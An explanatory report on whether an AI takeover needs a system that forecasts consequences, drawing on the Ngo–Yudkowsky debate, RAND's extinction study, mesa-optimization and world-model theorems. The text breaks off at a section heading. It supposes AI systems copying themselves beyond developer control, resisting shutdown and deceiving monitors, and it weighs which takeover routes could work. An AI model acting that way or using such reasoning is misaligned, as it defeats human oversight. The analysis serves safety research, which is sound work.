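# Does an AI takeover require an AI that predicts the consequences of its actions?

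## What a takeover is, and what it means to predict consequences

An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future, against human wishes, and people cannot reverse it. Researchers disagree about whether one could happen. The philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, summarizes the usual argument that it could: some future systems will choose actions because they promote a goal, and since power helps with almost any goal, many such systems will seek power. These systems have to predict what their actions will lead to. Whether only systems that do this could take over is a separate question, and people often assume the answer is yes.

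The answer affects what a cautious developer should do. If only a system that predicts consequences could take over, a developer could remove much of the danger by detecting or preventing that kind of prediction in its models, however capable they were in other ways. If other systems could also take over, a developer that found no such prediction in any of its models might still need to guard against a takeover.

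### Takeover, loss of control and extinction

Bales uses a narrower definition of takeover than the one above. For him it involves AI systems "actively seizing power", and he sets aside cases where people use AI to seize power for themselves, or where the world is so full of AI systems that people can no longer understand or shape it. The word "seizing" partly prejudges the question of this report, because it suggests that the system was trying to get power. The broader definition depends only on where control ends up and whether people can get it back, however it got there.

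Bales also distinguishes several things people could lose. One is the capacity to build a decent life, with food, shelter and company. Another is humanity's influence over the decisions that shape civilization, and he calls losing it disenfranchisement. A takeover in the sense used here is close to disenfranchisement, and it could in principle leave daily life comfortable.

Loss of control is the wider outcome in which people can no longer steer or correct AI systems, whether or not any system sought this. Published definitions of it differ. Bengio and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, require that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. They concentrate on active loss of control, where systems undermine oversight, and distinguish it from the passive kind, where people rely on AI so heavily that their oversight stops working. Their list of what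 a system would need includes the ability to carry out long-term plans, so the standard account of active loss of control already includes the assumption this report examines. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers both kinds in one definition.

Other work ties loss of control even less closely to an AI's goals. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, note that developers could lose control of a system that is merely unpredictable and pursues no goal. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*,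 describe how people could slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and states without an abrupt takeover.

Every takeover is a loss of control, but people could lose control of an AI in many ways without it taking over. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) draws an analogy to computer viruses, which have long spread almost irreversibly without making the internet collapse. A self-copying AI program that nobody could delete might likewise be out of control without being in charge of anything.

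Human extinction is another distinct outcome. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) points out that people could permanently lose control without going extinct, and might instead live in a dystopia or survive on the margins. Catastrophe can also happen while people remain in control, for instance if someone uses an obedient AI system to help make a weapon. Bales does link loss of control to extinction, because one safeguard is gone once the decisions are no longer made by people who care whether humanity survives.

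A takeover requires AI systems to gain control and keep it while people try to get it back. Loss of control requires only that attempts to correct the AI systems fail, and extinction requires only that something go irreversibly wrong. A system that predicts nothing might therefore be able to cause one of these outcomes but not another.

### Policies, training and world models

A policy is the rule, learned or written, that maps what an agent observes to what it does. In the standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) allow a policy to be a simple lookup table or a lengthy search, so an agent with a policy may or may not predict anything.

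Reinforcement learning is a way of producing a policy by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and training adjusts the policy so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. Nobody has to show the agent the right move. (Developers can also train a system on examples of what to do, and language models learn from both.)

The training distribution is the range of situations a system met in training and how often each came up. For an agent that learned the video game Pong, it might consist of millions of screens from matches against one programmed opponent. Frequency matters because a situation that came up only twice in those matches will have had little effect on the policy.

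A world model is information inside a system from which one can predict how the system's actions would change its environment. A researcher studying the system from outside might make those predictions, while the system itself uses the information in some other way. An agent could therefore have a world model without using it to plan. In *Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski gives the example of a guided missile that tracks its target with a simple model and steers by fixed formulas, without comparing possible courses. He adds that he isn't sure real missiles work this way.

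### A chess program and a Pong player

Deep Blue, the IBM machine that Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) describe, beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Programs of its type choose moves by searching ahead. The program lists its legal moves, the opponent's possible replies to each, its own replies to those, and so on for many moves. It scores the positions at the end of each sequence, then works backward, assuming that the opponent will always choose the reply that is worst for the program. It plays the move that guarantees the best score under that assumption. Deep Blue searched about 200 million positions a second.

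A forecast is an estimate, made before acting, of what would follow from a possible action. A planner chooses actions by forecasting and comparing their results, so Deep Blue was a planner, though only about chess. Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Consequentialist cognition* calls this way of choosing consequentialist, a term unrelated here to the moral theory of the same name. Engineers wrote Deep Blue's search by hand. If training instead produces a network that itself searches for options that score well on an objective of its own, researchers call the network a mesa-optimizer.

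Arbital compares the chess program with a Pong player that might not model what happens if it moves the paddle, and might just repeat what won before. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) describes a well-known player of roughly this sort. Its network took in the last four frames of the game and produced one number for each possible joystick action. The player took the action with the highest number, apart from occasional random moves. It averaged a score of 20 at Pong, compared with −3 for an expert human player.

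Those numbers came from a simple update. After a step of play, training moved the number for the action just taken toward

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward the step earned, s′ is the situation that came next, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest number the network itself gave to any action a′ in that situation. The factor γ makes later rewards count for less. If a point arrives, the step just before it gains value, then the step before that, and over millions of updates the effect of winning spreads back to the moves that led to it. All of this happens in training. During play the network turns a screen into numbers and does not work out what the next screen would look like.

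Deep Blue's estimates were about positions that its moves would produce. The Pong network estimates how much reward tends to follow an action in situations like the current one, without describing what the action would bring about. Its moves are therefore learned responses, meaning actions that a situation triggers because training reinforced the pattern, with no comparison of forecasts at the time of acting. Sutton and Barto describe values of this kind as predictions of reward, so someone could treat the Pong player as a very shallow planner, but it is more useful to classify systems by what their estimates contain.

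The difference shows when the game changes. If an engineer changed the knight's move in a chess program's move generator, the program would search under the new rule in its next game. A trained Pong agent can play worse after a smaller change. The programmed opponent in Pong moves its paddle up and down with the ball, and agents trained against it learn to judge the ball's height from that paddle. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) altered the game so that the opponent stands still after returning the ball. The agents played worse, though the change should not affect a player who watches the ball.

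Reinforcement learning and natural selection both select by past results, which means they keep behaviors because those behaviors worked before. Spiders weave webs because ancestors with web-weaving genes caught prey and reproduced, and nothing in that process had to predict that webs would catch prey. Arbital uses birth control to illustrate the limits of such selection. Human genes still reflect an environment without birth control because selection reacts only to what has already happened. But a process that can't predict consequences can produce something that can, as natural selection did when it produced humans. Knowing that reinforcement learning shaped a system therefore doesn't tell us whether the system plans.

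### Three meanings of "novel"

A novel action is an action or combination of actions unlike those rewarded or shown in training. Claims about what learned responses can and cannot do often depend on the word "novel", which can mean more than one thing.

The action itself may be new, as when a robot makes a movement it has never made before. Many agents rarely take a new action. An agent that plays Pong has only a few joystick positions and has tried them all. A language model produces text from a fixed set of word fragments, and it has produced all the common ones many times.

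More often the combination is new. An AI agent may routinely send emails, rent servers and copy files, but never have done the three during training in an order that leaves it running on a machine its developer doesn't know about. Whether behavior counts as a new action or a new combination of old ones depends on how finely it is divided. A computer command that nobody has typed before is a new action if each command counts as one action, but a new combination of old actions if each character does.

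Or the setting may be new while the actions and their order are familiar. This is true of the Pong player facing a motionless opponent, and of an agent that learned to delete files in a practice environment and now has access to a company's real ones. Even if the agent behaves just as it did in practice, the results can be quite different.

### Two meanings of "requires"

"A takeover requires a planner" could mean that a takeover is impossible without one, or that it is possible but very unlikely. A single counterexample, even a far-fetched one, would refute the first claim but not the second.

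The weaker claim also needs to specify the number of attempts. Suppose a safe has a million possible codes. A burglar who makes one random guess has a one-in-a-million chance of opening it, so it's natural to say that he needs the code. With a million independent random guesses, his chance is about 63%. Similarly, an outcome that is nearly impossible for one agent on one occasion can be likely across many copies of a model over several years, provided that failed attempts do little to prevent later ones and the safeguards don't change in the meantime.

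### Where the forecasting could happen

Even if a takeover needs predictions, they don't have to be inside the AI system that carries it out. Suppose an AI agent copies its own network to a server outside its developer's control. We could look in three places for a prediction of what the copying would achieve, and we might not find one in any of them.

The prediction could happen inside the network, between input and output. The network would represent what happens if the agent stays put and what happens if it copies itself, then compare the two to choose an action. None of this need appear in anything the agent writes, so researchers would have to examine the network's internal workings to find it.

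The forecast could also be in written reasoning. Many language models write out intermediate steps before they act. Each sentence might be a learned response to the text so far, while the text as a whole contains a list of options, their predicted results and a choice between them. The planner is then the network plus its notes, or a group of agents plus their messages. A person who reads the text may be able to see the plan, if the text reflects what causes the action.

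A person could do the forecasting, by working out that a copy of the agent beyond the developer's reach would be useful and instructing the agent to make one. The forecasting may also have happened much earlier, when somebody designed the system. Demski quotes the example of a bottle cap, which calculates nothing but keeps water in a bottle because a designer chose its shape for that purpose.

There may also be no such forecast anywhere. For example, among many variants of an agent, a few might pick up a habit of copying files, including their own, to any machine they can reach. Those variants would leave more copies than the rest, so after a while most of the agents still running would have the habit, although no person or program ever estimated where it would lead. Something similar can happen when there is plenty of forecasting, but only about smaller matters. Each manager who hands a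 task to an AI system may correctly predict the savings, while none of them predicts the combined effect of all the handovers.

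## The argument that an unprecedented takeover needs a planner

No AI system has ever taken over a country, let alone the world, so developers have no successful takeovers to train one on. Many people conclude that a system would have to work out for itself which actions would get it there. Different writers supply different parts of the reasoning, which put together goes like this:

1. A takeover would take a long chain of novel actions.
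2. Of all the chains of actions open to an AI system, very few would end in a takeover.
3. Learned responses suit the situations in which training reinforced them. In new situations they would almost never add up to one of the few chains that work.
4. The only other way to find a working chain is to forecast what possible actions would lead to.

If all four premises are true, a takeover requires a planner.

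In late 2021, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah gave a short version of this argument in a newsletter summary of fellow researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's views. Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is one of the best-known pessimists about advanced AI. Shah wrote that a high-impact plan made without forecasting "goes off the rails very quickly", and that long lists of shallow heuristics were unlikely to be enough. Yudkowsky asked for changes to several other sentences in the summary but not to these.

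Shah also said that forecasting is the simplest way to get such plans, so developers would arrive at it first. That supports the weaker meaning of "requires", in which a takeover without a planner would be very unlikely but perhaps possible. Yudkowsky has likewise said that much of his concern is about what happens first rather than what could be done in principle.

### How long and how new the chain would be

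In 2025 RAND, an American research organization, published a study of what an AI would have to do to drive humanity extinct. Extinction is different from takeover, but the study suggests how many things might have to go right for a takeover to succeed. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove this by examining whether an AI could use nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or climate change to cause extinction.

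The team thought that even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or more nuclear warheads, some people would probably survive and could rebuild the population. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. A combination of diseases might come close to killing everyone, but the AI would still have to reach the communities that had isolated themselves. The climate scenario was the most threatening. A few hundred megatons of certain greenhouse gases, less than the mass of plastic that people make in a year, could make the whole planet uninhabitable, but an AI would have to arrange their production without international monitors noticing.

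The team concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over key physical systems, such as chemical plants or the means of launching missiles
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep going without people to maintain it

Vermeer writes that none of the scenarios could happen by accident. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the study's judgment that extinction is implausible in these scenarios "unless an actor was intentionally seeking that outcome".

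This is some evidence that a planner would be needed, but the "actor" could be a person using an AI system. The team also chose its scenarios by asking how an AI might exploit three known threats, so it was unlikely to find a route to extinction that nobody intended.

A takeover might require killing far fewer people than extinction would. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, points out that conquerors seldom kill everyone. By its figures, the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the Dutch population, and the country surrendered. An AI that gained control in a similar way could cause extinction later, by any method and at any speed.

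Two of RAND's four requirements then no longer apply. The AI would not need extinction as its objective, and it could rely on the people under its control to keep the power stations running. It would still need some control over physical systems and some ability to persuade or deceive. One commenter complained that the reply gives no concrete strategy for doing this. The army in the Dutch case also did plenty of planning, and its opponents expected it to keep bombing. The chain may therefore be shorter than RAND's, but it would not necessarily be easier for a system that doesn't forecast to carry out.

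The chain as a whole would be new, but many of its parts might not be. Language models learn from text that includes accounts of coups, frauds and computer break-ins, and developers train them to write code and talk to people. Most of the novelty would then be in the combination and the setting. Arbital gives an example of a chain that crosses from one field to another. A chess move wins a game, the game wins a tournament, the prize money rents a car, and the driver takes the car to the supermarket for milk. Someone who has never done the whole thing can still put these ordinary links together by seeing what each one makes possible. A system with a learned response for each link would need something else to trigger those responses in the right order.

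### How few chains succeed

Suppose a takeover takes *n* steps, all of which have to succeed, and an agent gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others. Its chance of completing the chain is

*p*ⁿ

If a takeover takes 20 independent steps and each has a 99% chance of succeeding, the chance that all of them succeed is about 82%. At 90% per step it is about 12%, and at 50% it is about one in a million. The chance per step would be 50% if, for example, an AI chose at random between two options each time and only one of them worked. Only one of the 2²⁰ (just over a million) possible chains of choices would then lead to a takeover.

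The number of steps also matters, because small differences in reliability at each step become large differences over a long chain. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 200 steps only about 13% of the time. But reliability doesn't have to come from planning. An agent with well-practiced learned responses could be right more often than a planner with a poor model of the world. The calculation therefore supports the argument only if learned responses are unreliable in new situations.

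Real steps also aren't independent. An agent that gets money early will find many later steps easier, and one that people catch early may fail at everything afterward. If an agent could try each 50% step up to five times without penalty, it would complete all 20 about 53% of the time, so its chance of success depends heavily on whether people let it retry.

It is also unclear how many working chains there are. Everyone is dead in a great many possible states of the world, but that tells us little about how many paths to those states an agent could follow. A commenter on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, an essay about Yudkowsky's views, suggested that killing everyone should be easy because people can survive only within a narrow range of temperatures, pressures and atmospheres. RAND's team found the task hard because it asked how an AI could get to one of those states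 from here, with billions of people spread over the planet and trying to stay alive.

### Learned responses in new situations

Arbital uses the word "pseudoconsequentialist" for systems that behave in some ways as if they chose actions for their results, but have no explicit model or forecasts. Natural selection is one example, and the Pong player may be another. A third is a rat that has learned its way through a maze and repeats the turns that led to food last time. If the maze stays the same, those turns will lead to food again. An observer who only ever saw that maze couldn't tell whether the rat was repeating a habit or working out a route. If someone moves a wall, the habit takes the rat to a dead end, much as traits selected because they led to reproduction stopped doing so as reliably once people had birth control.

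In a September 2021 debate on Discord with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, Yudkowsky gives a similar account of cats. When a cat misses a mouse, the failure may adjust bits of its brain. Later its responses all tend toward catching mice because past results shaped them, even if no part of its brain is obviously searching for a way to catch one. People also search through plans they have only imagined, which Yudkowsky thinks is part of why humans have spaceships and cats do not.

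Yudkowsky's explanation is that the world is complicated, so even a simple goal can call for complicated behavior. A rulebook that told an official what to do in every situation, and reliably got the right result, would need an unmanageable number of rules. An official who understands the goal and can look at the situation needs far fewer. He allows that a nonhuman mind with a big enough memory might follow the giant rulebook, but somebody or something would have to write it first.

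In *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes of training powerful AI*, Gillen and Barnett (2024) apply the same idea to scientific projects on the scale of curing cancer or the Manhattan Project. Only a tiny fraction of possible action sequences succeed in such projects. Nobody can list the right actions beforehand, so the task can only be specified by its outcome, for example a treatment that removes all of a patient's cancer cells and leaves the other cells intact. The obstacles are varied and often unlike earlier ones. Gillen and Barnett argue that because there could be arbitrarily many obstacles, an AI can't have memorized a strategy for each, so it must be able to work out strategies as it goes.

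They conclude that such an AI would be approximately consequentialist, and they offer a simple definition of a consequentialist goal. Let A be the agent's early actions, S the state of the world some time later, and G whether the goal was achieved. The goal is consequentialist if

P(G | S, A) = P(G | S)

For this kind of goal, we can tell whether the agent succeeded from the outcome alone, without knowing what it did. Curing a patient is an example, but "always act kindly" isn't, because success depends on the actions themselves.

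However, the definition describes goals, not how a system pursues them. Winning at Pong fits the definition quite well, and the Pong network wins without forecasting anything. Also, even if an AI can't have memorized every strategy, it doesn't follow that it must calculate new ones. A child who has learned to carry digits can add numbers that no one has added before. However many obstacles a takeover involves, a limited number of learned responses might handle most of them if the obstacles share a limited number of patterns. How far trained networks can generalize in this way is an empirical question.

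A takeover would be a harder test than cancer research in one respect. Gillen and Barnett point out that opponents look for the strategies an agent has least experience with. Tumors can become resistant to drugs, but people trying to stop an AI system would study it and, once they found a situation it handled badly, try to put it there again. Learned responses that were good enough when people cooperated with the system could fail quickly against such opponents.

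Training might also produce a planner instead of learned responses, even if the developer didn't set out to build one. Hubinger and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, distinguish what a system is optimized for from what it optimizes. Training adjusts an image classifier until it makes few errors, but the classifier generally isn't searching for anything when it labels a picture. They call the training process the base optimizer, because it searches through possible settings of the network. If the trained network itself searches through options to meet some objective, they call it a mesa-optimizer, and it may lack safety properties that the training process had.

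One of the paper's authors, replying to Demski's essay on selection and control, explained why they had concentrated on networks that search. Given a very strange input, a system that selects among options will still pick one that scores well on its objective, while a controller, which acts without comparing options, seems more likely to stop working. This argument is close to the premise about learned responses. The author had "fairly low confidence" in it, since a system might behave coherently across a very broad range of situations without selecting among options.

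A system that selects actions by scoring their predicted consequences can also fail in unfamiliar situations, because its predictions can be wrong. If the rule for how knights move changed and nobody updated a chess program's move generator, the program would search just as deeply as before but choose bad or illegal moves. Forecasting helps in a new situation only if the system's model of the world is still accurate there or the system can correct it in time.

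The line between the two kinds of system may not be sharp either. Shah expects heuristics to become gradually less shallow as AI improves, until they produce the sort of plans that Yudkowsky calls consequentialist. He took Yudkowsky to expect a more abrupt change. If Shah is right, a developer who tested a series of models for planning would find that many planned to some extent, and could not use the argument to tell where in the series the danger begins.

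### Deep and shallow problem-solving

Much of the debate between Ngo and Yudkowsky is about whether an AI could be brilliant at some intellectual task and still be poorly suited to taking over the world. Ngo thought that an AI trained to prove theorems could become far better at it than any human without having goals about the real world. GPT-3, the leading language model of the time, could already do various reasoning tasks while showing little sign of pursuing goals. Ngo thought people seek power largely because their ancestors had to survive in a harsh environment and compete with one another. An AI that learned only mathematics would have no such history.

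Yudkowsky replied that people who don't know what a task involves will overestimate how separate it is from other tasks. He gave the example that a system trained to drive red cars very well would also be able to drive blue ones, because the two problems have so much in common. Humans prove theorems with brains that evolved for chipping handaxes and dealing with other humans. A system that learned to prove theorems in a similarly general way might not be far from being able to manipulate people. He called such general methods deep, and contrasted them with the huge number of shallow patterns that he thought GPT-3 had memorized.

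The two roughly agreed that one can recognize shallow learning by testing whether a system fails on an example slightly outside its training data. Blüml and colleagues ran a test of this kind with a motionless Pong opponent, and agents that had looked very skilled failed it.

Yudkowsky made a partial exception for mathematics. He could imagine a shallow system proving something like the ABC conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers, by memorizing a vast number of proof patterns and searching very deeply with them. He wasn't sure this would work, but he had no reason to rule it out. The proof would have to be readable by a computer, and the system wouldn't need to explain it to anyone. Ngo had in mind a more ambitious system that understood mathematics more deeply than people do.

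Yudkowsky thought an AI that did science would be much more dangerous than one that did mathematics. Scientific hypotheses are about the real world, so a system that forms them has to model it. A system that designs experiments has to look for a set-up whose results would differ depending on which hypothesis is true, and Yudkowsky counted that as planning. An AI that only analyzed data from a particle collider that people had built and run would fall somewhere between a mathematician and an active scientist. But he wanted a use for AI that would save the world, and he didn't see how this one could.

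Ngo answered that systems can differ in how well they reason about their effects on the world, and that training data might determine how well a given system does. He imagined an agent trained on experiments lasting hours or days. It might be excellent at those but lose track of what it was doing after a week or a month, because nothing in training had rewarded long-term memory. Yudkowsky thought such limits could help but might not hold. He recalled a language model that was trained on passages of about 380 tokens (word fragments) and could then handle about 4,000.

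For the argument about takeovers, the main disagreement between Ngo and Yudkowsky is over how much planning ability comes with other abilities. Ngo thinks developers could get a lot of useful intellectual work from systems that plan little, and that those systems would be badly equipped to carry out a long chain of actions in the world. Yudkowsky thinks systems that can do such work would usually be able to plan as well, whether or not anyone wanted them to.

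### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* sides with Yudkowsky. In an imagined conversation, one speaker asks the other to picture a list of every possible plan for curing cancer. Most would fail, and most of those that worked would involve acquiring resources in ways unfriendly to people. The hard part is finding a good plan, whether the system then acts on it or just prints it out.

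A commenter on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, evidently Ngo, asked what happens if we replace "cure cancer" with tasks such as beating a chess grandmaster, solving the Riemann hypothesis, founding a billion-dollar company, taking over the USA or taking over the galaxy. The reasoning clearly fails for chess, since chess programs search for good moves and do nothing harmful. The commenter guessed that it also fails for the Riemann hypothesis, but was willing to grant it for the galaxy. The reasoning has the same form in every case, so something else has to explain why it would hold for curing cancer when it fails for chess. Another commenter suggested that the answer depends on how difficult a task is and how isolated it is from the real world; the Riemann hypothesis, for example, is very difficult but also very isolated.

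Dupré reported on November 20, in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (2026), that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, had announced a proof of the hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge had worked on it with Claude, the company's AI model. He said the proof was more than 250,000 pages long and shared millions of lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its mathematics library, certified the proof as correct the next day, after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

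With that certification, an AI system has helped to solve one of the hardest problems in mathematics before any AI system has taken over the world. That fits Ngo's expectations, but it doesn't contradict Yudkowsky, because he made an exception for achievements such as proofs that a computer can check.

The proof is much weaker evidence about whether mathematical ability comes separately from the ability to plan in the world. Both men were discussing systems that had learned mathematics and little else, whereas Claude is a general-purpose model that also writes software and carries out tasks as an agent. Anthropic trained Claude for both abilities, so finding them together is no evidence that one brought the other with it, even though it is what one would expect if Yudkowsky were right about red and blue cars. A successful proof also doesn't show what goals a model has, or whether it found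 the proof by deep understanding or by an enormous number of shallow patterns. Claude also had help from Alpöge. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

The proof shows that AI can, in a sense, already complete an extremely long chain of novel steps, but mistakes in this chain are unusually easy to recover from. If each line of a ten-million-line proof had a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, the whole proof would be right only about once in 22,000 attempts. Lean improves those odds by rejecting bad steps immediately, and the failed attempts do no harm. An AI system that tried to deceive a government would have no such checker, and the government might respond to a mistake by shutting the system down.

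### Outcome pumps

Yudkowsky himself does not need the last premise, that only forecasting could find a working chain where learned responses fail. In the debate with Ngo, he suggests imagining a paperclip maximizer, a hypothetical AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, as a kind of mindless, malfunctioning time machine whose outputs in fact lead to more paperclips. An earlier essay of his describes a similar device, the Outcome Pump, which brings about whatever outcome its user specifies.

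A time machine of this sort makes no predictions. If killing the programmers would lead to more paperclips, it might produce whatever output leads to their deaths, without representing programmers or death. As Ngo and Yudkowsky discuss it, the danger comes from a strong and effective search for outcomes, and the details of the search matter much less. Yudkowsky later asked readers of the debate to put aside the notion of a consequentialist altogether and think first about powerful outcome pumps and only later about how they work.

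Arbital's entry is compatible with the same view. According to the entry, expecting a paperclip maximizer to improve its own abilities assumes that it can forecast what would happen if it did and if it didn't. But the entry also says that reasoning about the strategies that serve almost any goal, such as resisting shutdown, generally relies on "at least pseudoconsequentialism". On this account, a system could tend toward such strategies because they had worked before, without forecasting that they would work again.

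Time machines don't exist, so the thought experiment shows only that a takeover without forecasting is possible in principle. The closest real process is natural selection, which took hundreds of millions of years and an immense number of failures to produce eyes, wings and people. Whether an AI system could find a path to a takeover through a similar process depends on how many failures it could survive and how quickly it could learn from them.

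Yudkowsky's broad view also affects which safeguards look promising. Ngo asked about a system that only writes plans, leaving people to carry them out. Yudkowsky replied that if an AI designs a dangerous molecule, it hardly matters whether the AI sends the DNA sequence to a laboratory itself or a person retypes it into an email. Ngo then described a planner that considers only hypothetical situations. Yudkowsky granted that this might be noticeably less dangerous. But if someone gave it a description of the actual world as its hypothetical, it would produce plans for the actual world without any other change.

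If a consequentialist is anything that reliably brings about a particular outcome, then a takeover that looks deliberate requires one almost by definition, and a developer learns little from so broad a definition about what to look for inside a network. Yudkowsky accepts part of this objection. He warns that someone could inspect every neuron in a cat's brain and find no consequentialism in any of them, even though the whole cat is quite good at catching mice.

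Ngo was not convinced that the idea was precise enough to support predictions. In remarks reproduced in Shah and Yudkowsky's discussion, he compared it to the investor George Soros's theory of reflexivity, which an outsider may find suggestive without being able to tell what it rules out. He asked for a successful advance prediction from Yudkowsky's theory. Yudkowsky answered that this was the wrong standard because consequentialism is more like probability theory than Newton's theory of gravity. Newton's theory led astronomers to Neptune, he argued, but probability theory has had no comparable success, and people trust it because it organizes what they know. He thought the proper question was how closely real systems resemble consequentialism.

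Developers can make more use of the narrower claim that a takeover would need a system containing explicit forecasts, or at least the information to make them. Researchers can look for that information in a network, and several have tried to prove that any sufficiently capable agent must have it.

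## Proofs that broadly capable agents contain a model of their world

Not everyone accepts that a capable agent needs such information. The roboticist Rodney Brooks built mobile robots that moved around ordinary offices without supervision, and none had a central system holding a picture of the world. *Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) describes them as collections of parallel "activity producers", each linked directly to the world through sensing and acting, and only loosely to one another. Brooks is known for the view that the world is its own best model, meaning that a robot that can look at a wall when it gets there doesn't need a stored description of it.

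People who disagree with Brooks often cite the good regulator theorem of 1970, which proves much less than its usual summary, "anything that controls a system well must be a model of it". *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) points out that the "model" the theorem guarantees is only a fixed rule for choosing actions, and that a rule prescribing the same action in every situation would count.

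Richens and colleagues prove a stronger result about agents that can pursue many different goals. By "world model" they mean an estimate, with a limit on its error, of how likely each action in each situation is to lead to each possible next situation. The term has come to be used more loosely. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that people apply it to video generators, learned simulators and even action policies.

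### The environment and the goals

The environment in the theorem has a finite number of states, and in each state the agent chooses among at least two actions. The next state is random, and P is the probability that an action *a*, taken in state *s*, leads to state *s*′. The values of P for every combination of *s*, *a* and *s*′ completely describe how the environment works. The agent always sees which state it is in, the probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other.

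A goal is a list of sub-goals that the agent must achieve in order. A sub-goal might be to reach a certain state at the next step or at any later time. The number of sub-goals is the goal's depth, *n*. A goal can also offer alternatives. Richens and colleagues imagine a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine through a fixed series of operations or find an engineer and report the fault. If the repair is likely to fail, the robot does better to look for the engineer.

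Even a perfect agent will sometimes fail by chance, so the theorem compares an agent with the best possible one. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the highest chance any agent could have. With δ = 0.2, the agent must succeed at least 40% of the time at a goal where the best possible agent succeeds half the time. The theorem assumes almost nothing else about the agent except that it always does the same thing in the same circumstances.

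### How an agent's choices reveal probabilities

Suppose a robot is in a room with a door that often sticks. We want to find the probability that the door opens when the robot pushes it, using nothing but the robot's behavior. We give the robot a goal with two alternatives:

- press the left button, then push the closed door ten times and have it open at most *k* times
- press the right button, then push the closed door ten times and have it open more than *k* times

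After pressing a button, the robot can only keep returning to the door and pushing, so its first action is a bet on how often the door will open. With *k* = 10, the left button can't lose. As we lower *k*, the right button becomes a better bet, and we can estimate how many openings to expect from the value of *k* at which the robot switches buttons.

If the door opens with probability 0.3, the chance of more than two openings in ten pushes is 62%, and the chance of more than three is 35%. The best possible agent presses the right button when *k* is 2 and the left button when *k* is 3, and we would estimate the probability as 3 in 10 from that switch. An agent with a failure rate of 0.2 has to make the same choices, because in both cases the worse bet has less than 80% of the better bet's chance of success. With other probabilities, an imperfect agent might switch slightly too early or too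 late, which makes the estimate less precise.

Each push counts as two sub-goals, one for reaching and pushing the door and one for the outcome. The button adds another, so ten pushes make a goal of depth 21. We could fill in the table of probabilities without looking inside the robot by repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state. The robot's choices determine the table, so Richens and colleagues conclude that its policy already contained the information.

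### The error bound and rare events

If P̂ is the estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If δ = 0.2 and P = 0.5, the error with *n* = 5 is at most √(0.5/3.2), or about 0.40, so the estimate could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9. With *n* = 51, the error is at most √(0.5/40), or about 0.11. Halving this maximum takes goals about four times as deep. Depth can also make up for a poor success rate. An agent with δ = 0.9 might succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, but if it maintained that rate on goals with 401 sub-goals, the error would again be at most about 0.11.

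The bound is much less useful for rare outcomes. With P = 0.01 and *n* = 51, the bound is about 0.022, more than twice the probability itself, so it doesn't rule out an estimate of zero. If a door opened once in a hundred pushes, an agent with a failure rate of 0.2 could, in any series of up to 80 pushes, bet as if it never opened. The bound falls to the size of the probability at about 249 sub-goals for a one-in-a-hundred outcome and about 2.5 million for a one-in-a-million outcome. Richens and colleagues accept that imperfect agents may need to learn only the more common transitions.

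A takeover would include events that have never happened, some of them because they are improbable even when somebody tries to bring them about. An agent's policy might contain no information about these improbable events, in which case the agent couldn't plan for them, though it might still cause one by accident.

Other events have never happened because nobody has tried to cause them. P is the probability of an outcome once the agent has taken the action, so it can be high even for an action that no one has ever taken. An untested way into a computer network might work nine times in ten. The bound is as good for such a step as for a familiar one, as long as the agent is competent at goals that depend on it. But the only direct way to find out whether the agent is competent at those goals is to let it try, so nobody could be sure beforehand that the theorem applied.

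The theorem also doesn't explain where an agent would get information about untried actions. Zhu points out that language models are trained on text full of descriptions of actions and their consequences. A language model could combine these to estimate the consequences of an untried action, though the estimate could easily be wrong.

### The experiment

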